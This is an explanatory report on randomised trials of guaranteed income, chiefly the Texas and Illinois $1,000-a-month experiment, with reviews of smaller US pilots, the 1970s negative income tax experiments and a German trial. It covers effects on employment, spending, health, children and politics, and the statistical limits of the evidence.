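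Recipients also stayed out of work longer, with spells without a job lasting 0.8 months more on average than the control group's 7.8 months. In theory, this could be time well spent if the money lets people turn down a bad job and wait for a good one. Recipients were 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to have looked for work recently, but they sent about 0.8 fewer applications over three months than the control group's average of 5.5. They may have sent fewer because they were choosier or because they felt less urgency.

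The extra time seems to have done little to help recipients get better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues asked about pay, benefits, training, schedules, discrimination, safety, bosses and other aspects of their jobs, and found no improvement overall. Average hourly pay was $17.26 in the control group and 13 cents lower among recipients. The data are precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 58 cents an hour. The comparison includes only people with jobs, and the money changed who had one, but that change was probably too small to hide a real improvement.

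The results also don't support the idea that cash removes barriers to work, at least on average, but the test was weak. The researchers asked whether people had missed work in the past month because of illness or a lack of child care or transport. Only 2% of the control group had missed work for lack of child care and 3% for lack of transport, so even a large improvement would have been hard to detect. The question could also miss people who never applied for a job because their car had broken down.

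The payments had little effect on education. Recipients were no more likely to complete a degree, and enrolment in college or other courses after high school rose by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Recipients in their twenties may have studied slightly more, which would explain part of their larger fall in work, but this increase was not statistically significant.

The results on starting businesses were somewhat more promising. Recipients were more willing to take financial risks, and the share with an idea for a business was 4 percentage points higher than the control group's 58%. But the share who had ever started or helped to start one was about 30% in both groups. The confidence interval includes an increase of up to 2.5 points, and the effect seemed to grow in the third year. The businesses were small. One person printed T-shirts, and another bought a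 vending machine for a block of flats.

In the control group, 12% of people moved to a different local labour market. The share was 1.8 percentage points higher among recipients, though on the whole they did not move to places with better jobs. Recipients were also more likely to report a health problem that limited the work they could do. The share was 28% in the control group and 4 points higher among recipients. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that recipients may have seen a doctor more and received a diagnosis, or may have wanted a respectable reason for not working. The difference in reported health problems was no longer significant by the last interviews.

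### Why the estimates changed

The best-known figures come from the first version of the paper, which appeared in July 2024. The current version dates from January 2026, although its cover is dated 2025.

| | July 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the recipient's own income, per year | $1,500 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Fall in employment | 2.0 points | 3.9 points | 4.1 points |
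| Fall in weekly hours | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1 to 2 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Fall in household income per dollar paid | at least 21 cents | 29 cents | 28 cents |
| Average spell out of work, control group | 7.7 months | 7.8 months | 7.8 months |
| Extra time out of work for recipients | 1.1 months | 0.8 months | 0.8 months |
| Evidence on jobs and pay | Surveys | Surveys and wage records | Surveys and wage records |

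The abstract and introduction of the January 2026 version still contain a few older numbers, including a fall in income of about $2,000 and the 1.1 extra months out of work. The detailed results in the same version use updated numbers.

The estimate changed mainly because Vivalt and colleagues obtained the wage records. Their first version relied only on survey answers for jobs and pay. By September 2025, they had combined the surveys with the records, and the estimated fall in employment nearly doubled. The later change from 3.9 to 4.1 points is trivial compared with the margin of error, which is more than 3 points.

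In the surveys, recipients were 2.3 percentage points less likely than the control group to have a job, but in the wage records they were 6.6 points less likely. Recipients did not report more gig, temporary or informal work in the surveys, so a switch to gig work, which the wage records mostly miss, doesn't seem to explain the gap. Some recipients may have told interviewers they were working when they weren't. In a companion paper, the team found that recipients came to value work more and to think less well of people who don't work, which might have made it more embarrassing to admit to having no job.

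If that second explanation is right, the true fall is closer to the figure from the records. However, the records cover fewer than two-thirds of the participants, and people who gave a full Social Security number may differ from those who didn't. The best single estimate is 4.1 points, but anything from 2 to 7 is possible. The direction is much less in doubt, because every source shows a fall.

### What the lost work cost the government

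Even with the larger estimates, Vivalt and colleagues conclude that the lost work would cost taxpayers little. They use the marginal value of public funds, a standard measure that divides the benefit to recipients by the net cost to the government. A dollar given to someone is worth a dollar to them and costs the government that dollar plus any tax lost because the person earns less. The researchers estimate the lost tax at about 4 cents, so the ratio is 1 divided by 1.04, or 0.96.

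The loss is small because people on low incomes pay little or no income tax on an extra dollar of earnings, so the government loses mainly payroll tax. The combined payroll tax is 15.3% of wages, or about 4 cents on the 28 cents that households stopped earning. The calculation does not count the lost wages as a cost, because recipients gave them up by choice and got time in return. Someone who thinks society loses when people work less will find this too generous. But the calculation also leaves out any later benefits to children, which can be large in other programmes.

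The ratio would be lower for better-paid people. If a household that faced a 35% tax on extra earnings also gave up 28 cents of income for each dollar it received, the government would lose about 10 cents in tax and the ratio would be 0.91, still reasonably close to one. But the measure leaves out how the payments are funded. A national scheme would have to raise the money, probably through taxes that also discourage work.

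### Failure or choice

Both critics and supporters of guaranteed income have found support in these results. The libertarian magazine Reason stressed that recipients worked less without finding better jobs or starting businesses. It quoted a post on X in which Vivalt called a fall in household income of more than 20 cents per dollar "a pretty substantial effect". The estimate of that fall has since increased.

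The critics' strongest point is that the researchers mostly found none of the gains supporters had predicted, such as people training, holding out for a better job or starting a business. The study included enough careful measurements that the researchers should have seen such gains if they were large. The fall in employment is also not unique to this study. According to Corinth and Mayhew (2026), employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points in the four American trials with at least 500 recipients.

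Supporters reply that the fall in work is small and that people put the time to good use. Economic Security Project's *Addressing Misconceptions in 2024 Guaranteed Income Research* attributes the fall to parents spending more time caring for their children and to young people returning to education. As evidence it cites single parents, who worked 2.8 fewer hours a week, and interviews in which some of them described being more involved at home. The father in the restaurant is one example, and no doubt there were others. But the claim does not hold for recipients as a group. The phone diaries show no detectable increase in time spent on child care, even in households with children, and the increase in education is not statistically significant.

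Other arguments from the same organisation are weaker. The Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* cites a Seattle pilot in which participants' employment rose from 37% to 66%. But employment also rose by 15 points in the Texas and Illinois control group, whose members received $50 a month.

Supporters have a stronger case when their argument doesn't depend on recipients using their free time productively. Recipients were offered the same hourly pay as before, and no rule penalised them for working. With $1,000 coming in, some decided that an hour of their own time was worth more than an hour's wage. That time is a benefit to them, just as a new sofa would be. Vivalt and colleagues end their paper on this point, after saying that their results support both sides. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, a report for the Jain Family Institute, adds that it is unrealistic to ask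 a cash programme to pay for itself, since people rarely ask this of other social support.

Economists largely expected the drop in work. Before the results came out, the researchers asked economists affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research to predict them, and 43 answered the questions about employment. Their typical forecasts for work and hours were fairly accurate, though slightly too optimistic. They also expected larger increases in wages and enrolment in education than occurred.

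So it is fair to call the payments a failure if the aim was to lead people on low incomes to better work. As insurance, though, cash has to keep people's incomes up, not improve their careers, so the main concern is whether people cut back on work so much that the payments defeat their purpose. Households kept at least 62 cents of every dollar, which is far from that point.

A permanent payment might reduce work by more, since nobody in the study could plan on having the money after October 2023. Recipients saved almost none of the money and treated it as part of their regular income. If they had spread it over the rest of their lives, as economists often assume people do with a temporary windfall, they would have saved about 90% of it and spent only about $95 a month more than the control group. The results are therefore a somewhat better guide to the effects of a permanent payment than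 theory would suggest. But people need more confidence to give up a job than to spend a monthly payment, and three years may not have been long enough for recipients to gain that confidence.

### What the design can say about people who lose their jobs

At enrolment, 58% of the participants had a job. For them, the experiment tested the effect of extra money on people in work, not the effect of support after a layoff. Pathways to Work, a US government clearinghouse for evidence on employment programmes, lists the other 42% as unemployed. Economists normally use that word only for people who want a job and are looking for one, but this group also included people who were at home with children, studying or ill. During the trial, 13% of the control group said they were not working because they could not find suitable work, and the same share cited personal or family responsibilities.

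Vivalt and colleagues report separate results by age, sex, income, education, state, parenthood and method of recruitment, but not by whether people had a job when the study began. That breakdown would have been useful, because about 1,260 participants had no job at that point, and about 400 of them would have received the $1,000. It would still have grouped people who had recently been laid off with people who had been out of work for a long time.

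The participants also differ from the workers likely to lose office jobs to AI. On average they had worked for about seven of the previous twelve months and had held 2.6 jobs in three years, so moving in and out of work was normal for them. Nobody in the study was over 40 when it began. The researchers found no reduction in work among recipients with a bachelor's degree, who are probably the most similar to displaced office workers, but this group was only a fifth of the sample and the estimate is imprecise.

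The result on time out of work is the most useful one for judging basic income as a cushion against job loss. The average spell without a job in the control group was 7.8 months, longer than the 26 weeks that unemployment insurance usually lasts. Recipients were paid throughout their search and took less than a month longer than the control group to find work. Unemployment insurance stops when a person takes a job, which gives people a reason to delay. The $1,000 payments continued after recipients found work, which may be why the delay was short compared with what studies of longer unemployment insurance usually find.

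The experiment ran while employers were hiring again after the slump of 2020. Recipients cut back on work more in Texas, where jobs grew faster than in Illinois. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to leave a job when they expect to find another easily, though Texas also had lower living costs and less generous benefits. If they are right, recipients would be less likely to leave their jobs in a labour market weakened by AI, and the 4.1-point drop would overstate how many would choose not to work. People who had already lost their jobs would be looking for work with the same $1,000 a month but far fewer vacancies, and the experiment provides no evidence on how long that would take.

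## What the Texas and Illinois money did to spending, health, children and politics

Recipients in Texas and Illinois lost about 28 cents of other household income for every dollar they received, so their total income still rose by most of the payment. The research team has reported in a series of papers on the same 3,000 participants that the payments raised spending in all three years but added almost nothing to wealth. Most of the improvement in how people felt was gone by the second year.

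### Spending, saving and debt

Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, estimate that recipients spent $310 a month more than the control group, or about 7% more (95% confidence interval $184 to $435). Food accounted for $67 of this, rent for $52, and car payments and insurance for $30. Spending on alcohol, tobacco, drugs and gambling rose by about $13 in total. Gifts and loans to relatives and charity rose by the largest proportion, 26%, but by only $22 a month. In Oakland, Rhodes had wanted to know whether relatives would press recipients for money. In this experiment, recipients passed on about 2% of the transfers.

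The $310 is a third of the extra $950 a month that the treatment group received. Lost earnings explain part of the gap, but more than 40 cents of each dollar are still unaccounted for. Recipients probably spent most of that too but didn't report it, because people forget irregular purchases when they answer surveys. The US government's household survey, which gave almost the same totals for similar people, captures only about 73% of comparable consumer spending. Bartik and colleagues conclude that recipients spent between 65 and 81 cents of each dollar. They used an early, smaller estimate of the lost earnings, and the current one would lower both figures by about 6 cents.

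Very little of the money turned into wealth. When the study began, the median household had about $800 in financial assets, and fewer than 40% could have paid an unexpected bill of $400. During the study, recipients had about $1,000 more in financial assets than the control group, but they also owed about $1,800 more, partly on car loans. Their net worth was about $1,000 lower. These estimates are imprecise, but the researchers can rule out a gain in net worth of more than about $5,700, a sixth of the extra $34,200 each recipient got over three years. Some people seem to have saved for a while and then spent the savings. Recipients' peak savings were about $2,400 higher than the control group's.

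Recipients' regular spending varied about a fifth less from month to month than the control group's. They were better able to handle a large unexpected expense, and their credit scores rose by about 6 points. But they fell behind on debts and went bankrupt as often as the control group.

Some of the new spending was hard to reverse. Recipients spent about $11 a month more than the control group on housing in the first year and $58 more in the third. Their minimum monthly loan payments were about $50 higher, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The share who moved to a new home was 4 percentage points higher than in the control group. Rhodes told Saldana (2025), in *$1,000-a-month pilot in Texas and Illinois*, that some participants had the money for better housing but couldn't move because their credit score was too low or their income was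 below three times the rent. Someone living on a basic income after a layoff could face the same rules.

### Health, and what a precise null result shows

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that in the first year recipients were less stressed and less distressed than the control group, and less often short of food. The difference in stress was almost a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about 54th place out of 100. By the second year the difference in stress had vanished, and by the end of the programme recipients were no better able than the control group to meet their food needs.

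Physical health did not improve at any stage, either in the surveys or in medical tests. Nurses and technicians visited 1,206 participants at home, measured their weight and blood pressure, and took blood to test for diabetes risk, cholesterol and inflammation. The visits had two weaknesses: late funding meant they ran from the last month of the payments until four months afterwards, and 63% of the invited recipients took part compared with 55% of the invited control group. But average blood sugar, cholesterol and weight change slowly, so a large improvement over three years would probably still have been visible.

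The payments had no statistically significant effect on deaths or self-reported physical health, but the health result is much more informative. Few people of this age die, and the confidence interval for mortality is so wide that it includes a 79% fall. The payments could have had no effect or prevented most deaths, so we learn almost nothing from that result. For physical health, the confidence interval rules out any improvement larger than 0.02 standard deviations, which would move a person from 50th place out of 100 to about 51st. Economists call this a precise null, meaning that the study could have detected even a small benefit but found none.

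Miller and colleagues also tested whether income alone explains why participants with higher incomes were healthier at the start of the study, as richer people are almost everywhere. They calculated how much better people's health was for each extra $11,400 a year, the difference between the recipients' payments and the control group's. If income alone caused the gap, recipients' health should have improved by that much. The researchers can reject an improvement that large for every main survey measure of mental and physical health. The predicted improvement is somewhat too large, though, because a person's income in one year partly reflects many earlier years of being rich or poor, which a three-year payment can't change.

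Recipients used more medical care. They spent about $20 a month more on it, went to the dentist more, and had 19% more emergency department visits and 23% more hospital stays. The 41 economists who gave the team health forecasts had, on average, expected hospital stays to fall. It is hard to say whether the extra care was a good sign. It might lead to better health later, but recipients did not find care easier to get or afford. Miller and colleagues suggest that an appointment can reveal a need for further treatment that the patient can't afford.

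Some people may also have benefited more than the average suggests. Participants who had been skipping care because of its cost were the only subgroup whose mental and physical health both seemed to improve, but none of the differences between subgroups holds up after statistical correction. Miller and colleagues conclude that governments that want better health should pay for health programmes. They note that Medicaid coverage raises medical spending by about seven times as much as these payments did.

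### Children and other people in the household

More than 4,000 children lived in the participants' households. In theory, cash could help them in two main ways. Parents could buy more for their children, or they could become less stressed and therefore more patient. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, found more support for the first. Recipients spent 12.6% more on items such as children's clothes and baby products. Parents' stress fell only in the first year, as it did for participants in general.

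Parents who received the money also scored about 0.05 standard deviations higher on a standard parenting questionnaire, mainly because they reported supervising their children more closely. They were somewhat less likely to report physical punishment. The gains were largest in families below the poverty line. The phone diaries showed no matching rise in time spent on child care, though parents can keep better track of a teenager without spending more time with them. The scores are based on parents' own reports, which are weaker evidence than an outside observer's would be.

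The same parents reported more stress, difficulties and behaviour problems in their children, especially in girls and in children aged 5 to 17. Krause and colleagues think closer supervision may have led parents to notice problems they would otherwise have missed. This is plausible, but the study can't show whether the children were actually doing worse.

School records are less open to this doubt, and they show little change in attendance, repeated grades, suspensions or expulsions. Children of recipients in Illinois got slightly worse grades, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction. Only about 600 children were old enough for college by the end, too few to tell whether the money affected college attendance. Families were more likely to move, but by most measures their new neighbourhoods were no better, apart from being closer to schools and daycare centres.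 The payments did not lead people to have more children, and the researchers can rule out an increase of more than about 15%.

Rhodes acknowledged to Saldana that the team had hoped for larger effects on children. Three years may be too short to see some effects, since better parenting might benefit children only in adulthood, but the study has not yet shown such delayed benefits.

The money also affected the other adults in the household. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found that their combined income fell by about $1,700 a year, and that recipients' partners were less likely to be promoted or to move to a better job. But these other household members were significantly more likely to be in education or training. Recipients themselves hardly studied more, so the better evidence that cash helps people retrain may come from the rest of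 the household. Couples were no more or less likely to stay together. Some signs of violence between partners became rarer, particularly for women, but few people reported any violence, and most of these results are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Politics and attitudes to work

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that $1,000 a month had no effect on recipients' turnout or other political activity. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the usual link between income and turnout. Recipients' political preferences, trust in government and support for democracy also stayed much the same. Richer Americans vote more and tend to be more conservative on economic questions, but these results suggest that money itself is not the reason. One recipient did start going to political events, but credited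 a friend they had met while volunteering at a health clinic.

The exceptions were small. On a scale from 0 to 100, recipients rated both their own racial group and others about 2 points higher than the control group did. They also felt warmer towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. OpenResearch suggests that people in a better mood judge everybody more kindly. If so, the effect should have weakened after the first year, when recipients' general well-being returned to the level of the control group.

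Recipients also came to see work as slightly more important for individuals and society, even though they worked less. There is some evidence that they became a little more inclined to make work a condition of government help. These findings run against critics' fear that free money weakens the belief in work, and against the expectation supporters might have that people who have lived on unconditional cash will want it for others.

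The results are weak evidence of how a national basic income would affect politics, because the money came from private donors and nobody could thank or blame the government for it. OpenResearch thinks this is why its results differ from earlier studies, in which government payments and layoffs did change people's politics. A payment that politicians created and could cut might well affect votes.

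### Why the gains in well-being faded

Some effects of the payments lasted for three years and others did not:

| Recipients compared with the control group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly spending | Under $300 higher | Higher | About $330 higher |
| Swings in monthly spending | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller, by the widest margin |
| Stress and mental distress | Lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |
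| Problems affording food | Fewer | Fading | No clear difference |
| Confidence about their finances | Higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Net worth (imprecise) | Not measured | About $1,000 higher | About $2,800 lower |

Vivalt and colleagues found the same pattern in answers to broader questions about well-being, with a gain in the first year and none in the next two.

The most obvious explanation is that the payments were about to end. Participants knew from the start that the payments would last three years, and the organisers sent reminders from October 2022. But the reduction in stress had already disappeared during the second year, which ended that month, so the reminders can't have caused this. They may explain why recipients' confidence about their finances lasted until the third year and then fell. By then recipients had higher rents and loan payments and no extra savings,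 which Miller and colleagues suggest as a reason for their stress.

Another explanation is adaptation, meaning that people get used to having more money and it stops making them feel better. That would explain why the improvement in mood faded while the extra spending continued. It explains the results on food less well, because getting used to a higher income should not make meals harder to afford, and recipients were still spending more on food than the control group.

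The pandemic could explain both. The first year of payments ran from November 2020 to October 2021, when jobs were harder to find and $1,000 may have prevented more hardship. As the economy recovered, more of the control group found work and wages for low-paid jobs rose quickly, while the payment stayed at $1,000, so the control group may have caught up. Miller and colleagues chart the difference between the groups in each year, which would shrink in the same way whether the control group's stress fell or the recipients' stress rose.

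The design makes it hard to separate the effects of adaptation, the pandemic recovery and the approaching end of the payments. Everyone's payments started in the same month and stopped in the same month, so all recipients had their first year of extra money during the pandemic and their last in the third year. Staggered start dates would have separated adaptation from the recovery. The 2017 plan to pay a few people for five years would have helped isolate the effect of the approaching end, because those recipients would have had two years of payments left in late 2023.

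The experiment gave extra money to people whose earnings were mostly rising, while a buffer would go to people whose earnings had just collapsed. Its results therefore don't show that a payment meant to cushion job loss stops working after a year. Getting used to extra money differs from getting used to a loss, and the study did not test whether cash prevents the lasting distress of being unable to pay the bills. Recipients' spending did stay higher and steadier, and those are the effects a buffer most needs. The case for a long-term payment should rest on them, not on expected gains in happiness or health.

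The results on savings are more worrying for a temporary scheme. After three years of payments, recipients had no more to fall back on than the control group, and many had a higher rent. If a government paid displaced workers for a fixed period and jobs had not returned when it ended, many could be in financial trouble within months. A permanent payment would avoid this, and their lack of savings would matter less.

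Bartik, Broockman and colleagues are now studying what happened after the money stopped. In *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, they plan to compare the two groups from November 2023 to March 2026. The surveys are now shorter and only online, and neither group still receives a monthly payment that might encourage people to answer, so the researchers will prioritize official and credit records where they exist. Those records should show whether former recipients fell behind on debts they took on while the payments lasted.

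## Other randomised trials of guaranteed income

Many American cities and charities began paying guaranteed incomes around the same time as the Texas and Illinois experiment, mostly to far fewer people. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. They calculate that the pilots paid $481 million to about 41,000 people and the average pilot paid $616 a month for a year and a half. They work for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, but took their figures from the evaluators' own reports.

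Most of the pilots provide no evidence about work, because 70 have not published results for individuals. Of the other 52, 35 chose recipients at random, and 30 of those reported employment outcomes.

### Two averages from the same trials

Across the 30 trials, the share of recipients with a job rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points relative to the control groups. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, it fell by an average of 3.2 points relative to controls.

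The average shows a rise because it gives every trial equal weight. A trial in Columbia, South Carolina, with 100 recipients counts as much as one in Los Angeles with 3,202. The four large trials include 55% of all recipients but supply only four of the 30 results, and the other 26 trials show an average rise of 1.4 points. If every recipient counted equally, the average across all 30 trials would be a fall of 0.4 points.

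The average rise of 0.8 points also depends heavily on individual trials. It would be 0.1 without Denver's trial, which showed a rise of 20 points, and 1.4 without the trial in Montgomery County, Maryland, which showed a fall of 19. Thirteen trials showed a rise, 15 a fall and two no change. Because the results vary so much, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 4.

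Some of the variation in the estimates comes from how researchers measured employment. Baltimore's evaluators counted unpaid work at home as a job. Where evaluators gave no estimate, Corinth and Mayhew calculated one by comparing how much employment had changed in each group since the start. They estimated a rise of 10 percentage points for Oakland Resilient Families, because its recipients started 4 points behind the control group and were 6 points ahead when the payments ended.

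### What a small trial can detect

Most of the scatter is probably chance. Half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer, and the median control group had 175 people. On average, 53% of recipients had a job at the start. Statisticians estimate the smallest effect that a trial of a given size can reliably detect with this formula:

2.8 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the share of people with a job, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far apart the groups will typically be by chance. An estimate has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as statistically significant. If the true effect were that large, half of all trials would miss it, so researchers add another 0.84 standard errors, for a total of 2.8, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

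For the typical trial, p(1 − p) is 0.53 × 0.47, or 0.249, and 1/151 + 1/175 is 0.0123, so the standard error is 5.5 percentage points. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is about 15 points. For groups of 1,000 and 2,000, as in Texas and Illinois, the same formula gives about 5 points. Vivalt and colleagues could detect slightly smaller effects by using repeated surveys.

If the payments really cut employment by 4 percentage points, the typical trial would find a statistically significant fall only about one time in nine, and would show a rise nearly one time in four. Any significant fall would have to be at least 11 points, almost three times the true effect. A city that pays 150 people and reports no significant effect on work has therefore learned very little about whether the payments make people work less.

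### How dropouts can create an effect

Attrition makes this worse. In the 26 trials for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate attrition, an average of 37% of participants dropped out of the data, and in one trial 67% did. If the typical trial loses 37% of each group, the smallest effect it can reliably detect rises to almost 20 points.

Dropouts can also create an effect that does not exist. Suppose a payment changes nothing, and 53 of every 100 people in each group have jobs. In each group, 37 of every 100 people stop answering surveys. Recipients drop out at about the same rate whether or not they have jobs, so 20 of the 37 have jobs and 17 don't. In the control group, people with jobs are more likely to drop out, because they are busy and the study pays them almost nothing, so 24 of the 37 have jobs and 13 don't. Among the 63 people left in each group, the researchers find 33 recipients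 with jobs (52%) and 29 control group members with jobs (46%), and they report that the payment raised employment by 6 points.

In this example the result is wrong even though both groups lost the same share of participants, 37%. Evaluators often cite equal losses to reassure readers. Wage records avoid much of the problem, but nearly all the American pilots relied on surveys alone.

### Five American trials

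The table lists four of the best-known trials along with Stockton's, which was one of the earliest. The last column applies the formula above to each trial's original groups, assuming that 53% of people have a job and nobody drops out.

| Trial | Payment | Recipients / control group | Effect on share with a job | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockton, California | $500 a month for 2 years | 131 / 200 | +7 points | 16 points |
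| Los Angeles | $1,000 a month for 1 year | 3,202 / 4,992 | −4 points | 3 points |
| Compton, California | $300 to $720 a month for 2 years | 695 / 1,402 | −5 points | 6 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | $200 to $400 a month for 9 months | 1,067 / 730 | +0.2 points | 7 points |
| Baby's First Years, four areas | $333 a month for over 6 years | 400 / 600 | −1 point | 9 points |

Stockton's trial began paying people in February 2019, before the pandemic, and the Economic Security Project helped fund it. The 7-point rise is less than half the smallest effect a trial of that size could reliably detect, so the result is consistent with a large gain, no effect or a small loss.

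Los Angeles ran the largest trial, paying $38.4 million to people in deep poverty, slightly more than the Texas and Illinois experiment paid its main group. But the researchers relied on surveys and lost 55% of the sample. Enough people remained to detect a change of about 5 points, so chance is a smaller concern than not knowing how the missing people were doing. A larger sample would not have solved that problem.

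In Compton, the payment depended on the number of children in the household, and some families got it every two weeks and others every three months. Landry, whose colleagues at the Jain Family Institute evaluated the programme, reports that about 346 recipients, half of the original group, answered the survey at 18 months. Covid-19 killed a member of the household for 7% of participants.

In the Chelsea trial, about 1,026 of the 1,067 recipients answered the surveys, and the payments had almost no effect on employment. But the payments lasted only from September 2020 to May 2021, and few people would leave a job for at most $400 a month for nine months.

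Baby's First Years tested whether cash helps young children develop. Researchers recruited mothers with newborns and incomes near or below the poverty line in New York, New Orleans, Omaha, and Minneapolis and St Paul. They gave each mother either $333 or $20 a month on a debit card labelled "4MyBaby". *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on the main measures at age four, which included language and behaviour. Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues found no effect on the children's brain activity either. Mothers who received the larger payment spent more money and time on their children, according to the Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Regular, Monthly Unconditional Cash Gift Increases Families' Time and Money on Children* (2025). The trial is the longest of the 30, and it gives little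 sign that small payments over several years draw mothers out of work.

Reviewers disagree about which trials to trust. Landry required random assignment, a large sample, a published analysis plan, evidence that the randomisation had worked and similar dropout in both groups. The trials in Texas and Illinois, Compton and Chelsea met those conditions, as did Baby's First Years. In a report for Cook County, Illinois, University of Chicago Urban Labs chose the same trials except Chelsea's. By Corinth and Mayhew's figures, the average fall in employment was 2.5 percentage points across the trials Landry chose and 3.4 across those Urban Labs chose. Neither list includes Los Angeles, so the fall doesn't depend on that trial, but the lists overlap too heavily to count as independent confirmation.

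Landry nevertheless concluded in December 2024 that the combined evidence fitted "no appreciable work disincentive". That conclusion would be harder to defend now, because Vivalt and colleagues have since roughly doubled their estimate for Texas and Illinois. The size of the payment probably matters too. Among the four trials that Landry chose and the one in Los Angeles, employment fell by 4 or 5 percentage points where payments averaged about $500 a month or more. It hardly changed in Chelsea and Baby's First Years, where nobody got more than $400. Corinth and Mayhew found no such pattern across all 30 trials, though the small ones may be too noisy to show it.

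### The negative income tax experiments of the 1970s

Half a century earlier, the US government ran four large randomised trials of a negative income tax, starting in 1968, and Canada ran a fifth in Manitoba from 1974 to 1978. Families were guaranteed a minimum payment, which fell as they earned more. Researchers varied the guaranteed amount and the rate at which the payment fell to see how families responded. Dropout was a problem in these trials too. *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024) describes one that began with 1,799 families and ended with 967.

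For decades, reviewers summarised the results of the North American income maintenance experiments as small cuts in work that were mostly not statistically significant, except in Seattle and Denver. Journalists often quoted figures from Manitoba showing that men worked 1% fewer hours and married women 3% fewer. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*, reanalysed the data for two-parent families and concluded that the reviewers' summary was wrong. Dolan (2026) reports in *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* that the Journal of Public Economics has since published the study.

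Part of the problem was missing data. Manitoba's experiment ended without money for analysis or a final report, and most of its records stayed on paper. Riddell and Riddell copied the missing files by hand from an archive in Winnipeg, which increased the sample of couples by 65% to 821. In New Jersey, the original analysts had dropped about half of the families, including couples who separated, and had used only the middle two years of the three-year experiment. Riddell and Riddell included the dropped families and all three years.

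They also found that random assignment had failed in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle, where the paid and unpaid families differed before the payments began. Every unpaid family in Seattle joined in December 1970, but half of the paid families joined between August and October 1971. In between, mass layoffs at Boeing pushed local unemployment to about 14%. Gary's steel industry also cut jobs while families were enrolling. These two cities are the closest the experiments came to testing cash payments during a sudden collapse in local jobs, but the collapse probably made the comparison between paid and unpaid families unreliable.

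The remaining three experiments show larger cuts in work:

| Effect of offering a negative income tax | Denver | Winnipeg, Manitoba | New Jersey and Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wives' hours per year | −101 (21%) | −144 (26%) | −86 (36%) |
| Wives with a job | 22% fewer | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Husbands' hours per year | −173 (10%) | −123 (8%) | −35 (not significant) |
| Husbands with a job | 6% fewer | 5% fewer | No significant change |

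The percentage falls for wives look large because few wives had jobs. In New Jersey, a fall of 5 percentage points in the share of wives working meant a third fewer had jobs. Wives worked about 1.7 to 2.8 fewer hours a week, and husbands in Denver worked 3.3 fewer. These reductions are still larger than the 1.3 hours in Texas and Illinois. Part of the difference is expected, because a negative income tax discourages work more than a flat payment does.

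There is good reason to trust the new estimates, because Riddell and Riddell's figure for wives in Denver, where the data were already fairly complete, almost exactly matches the official one from the 1980s. The estimate for New Jersey husbands is the least reliable, because the men who dropped out had worked different hours from those who stayed.

The reanalysis also strengthens part of the case for the payments. In Winnipeg, wives in families offered the payments were 27% more satisfied with how the couple divided household tasks, and they reported being happier and more socially active. The effects on husbands were smaller. The experiments had been notorious for a finding that the payments broke up marriages, and Dolan writes that this reduced support in Congress. Riddell and Riddell traced the marriage finding entirely to Seattle and found no effect on divorce in Denver or Winnipeg.

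For single mothers, by contrast, Riddell and Riddell (2024) found in *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* that the offer increased work in Denver and Manitoba. Unlike most of the couples, these mothers could already claim welfare, and supporters of a negative income tax had argued that it would discourage work less than welfare did. So the effect of a new payment on work depends partly on what it replaces.

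### The German trial

A German trial gave people €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. The German Institute for Economic Research (DIW Berlin) ran it with an association called Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income"). According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, 122 people received the money and about 140,000 private donors paid for the trial. In April 2025, DIW Berlin announced that recipients had not withdrawn from the labour market.

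Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, analysed 107 recipients and a control group of 1,580. More than two million people had applied. The researchers accepted people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone, had a personal income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month and had not been unemployed for more than a year. They sorted applicants into blocks of 32 similar people and randomly chose two in each block to receive the money. They measured employment using records that employers send to the social security system, so the main result doesn't depend on who answered surveys.

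Employment was 0.3 percentage points lower among recipients than in the control group, and the researchers can rule out a change of more than about 5 points in either direction. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, a difference that is not statistically significant. The share with a full-time job was 5 points lower and the share with a part-time job was 3 points higher, but neither difference is significant by the usual standard. Lost taxes and social insurance contributions came to about €90 a month, or 7.5% of the payment. The comparable loss in Texas and Illinois was about 4%, and German workers pay more in contributions on each euro they earn. Bernhard and colleagues reached the same conclusions in a 2026 version of the paper.

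A sample of 107 recipients would normally be too small to detect an effect on employment of less than about 15 percentage points. The German estimate is more precise because about 94% of the participants had work when the trial began, and when nearly everyone in both groups has a job, their employment rates differ much less by chance.

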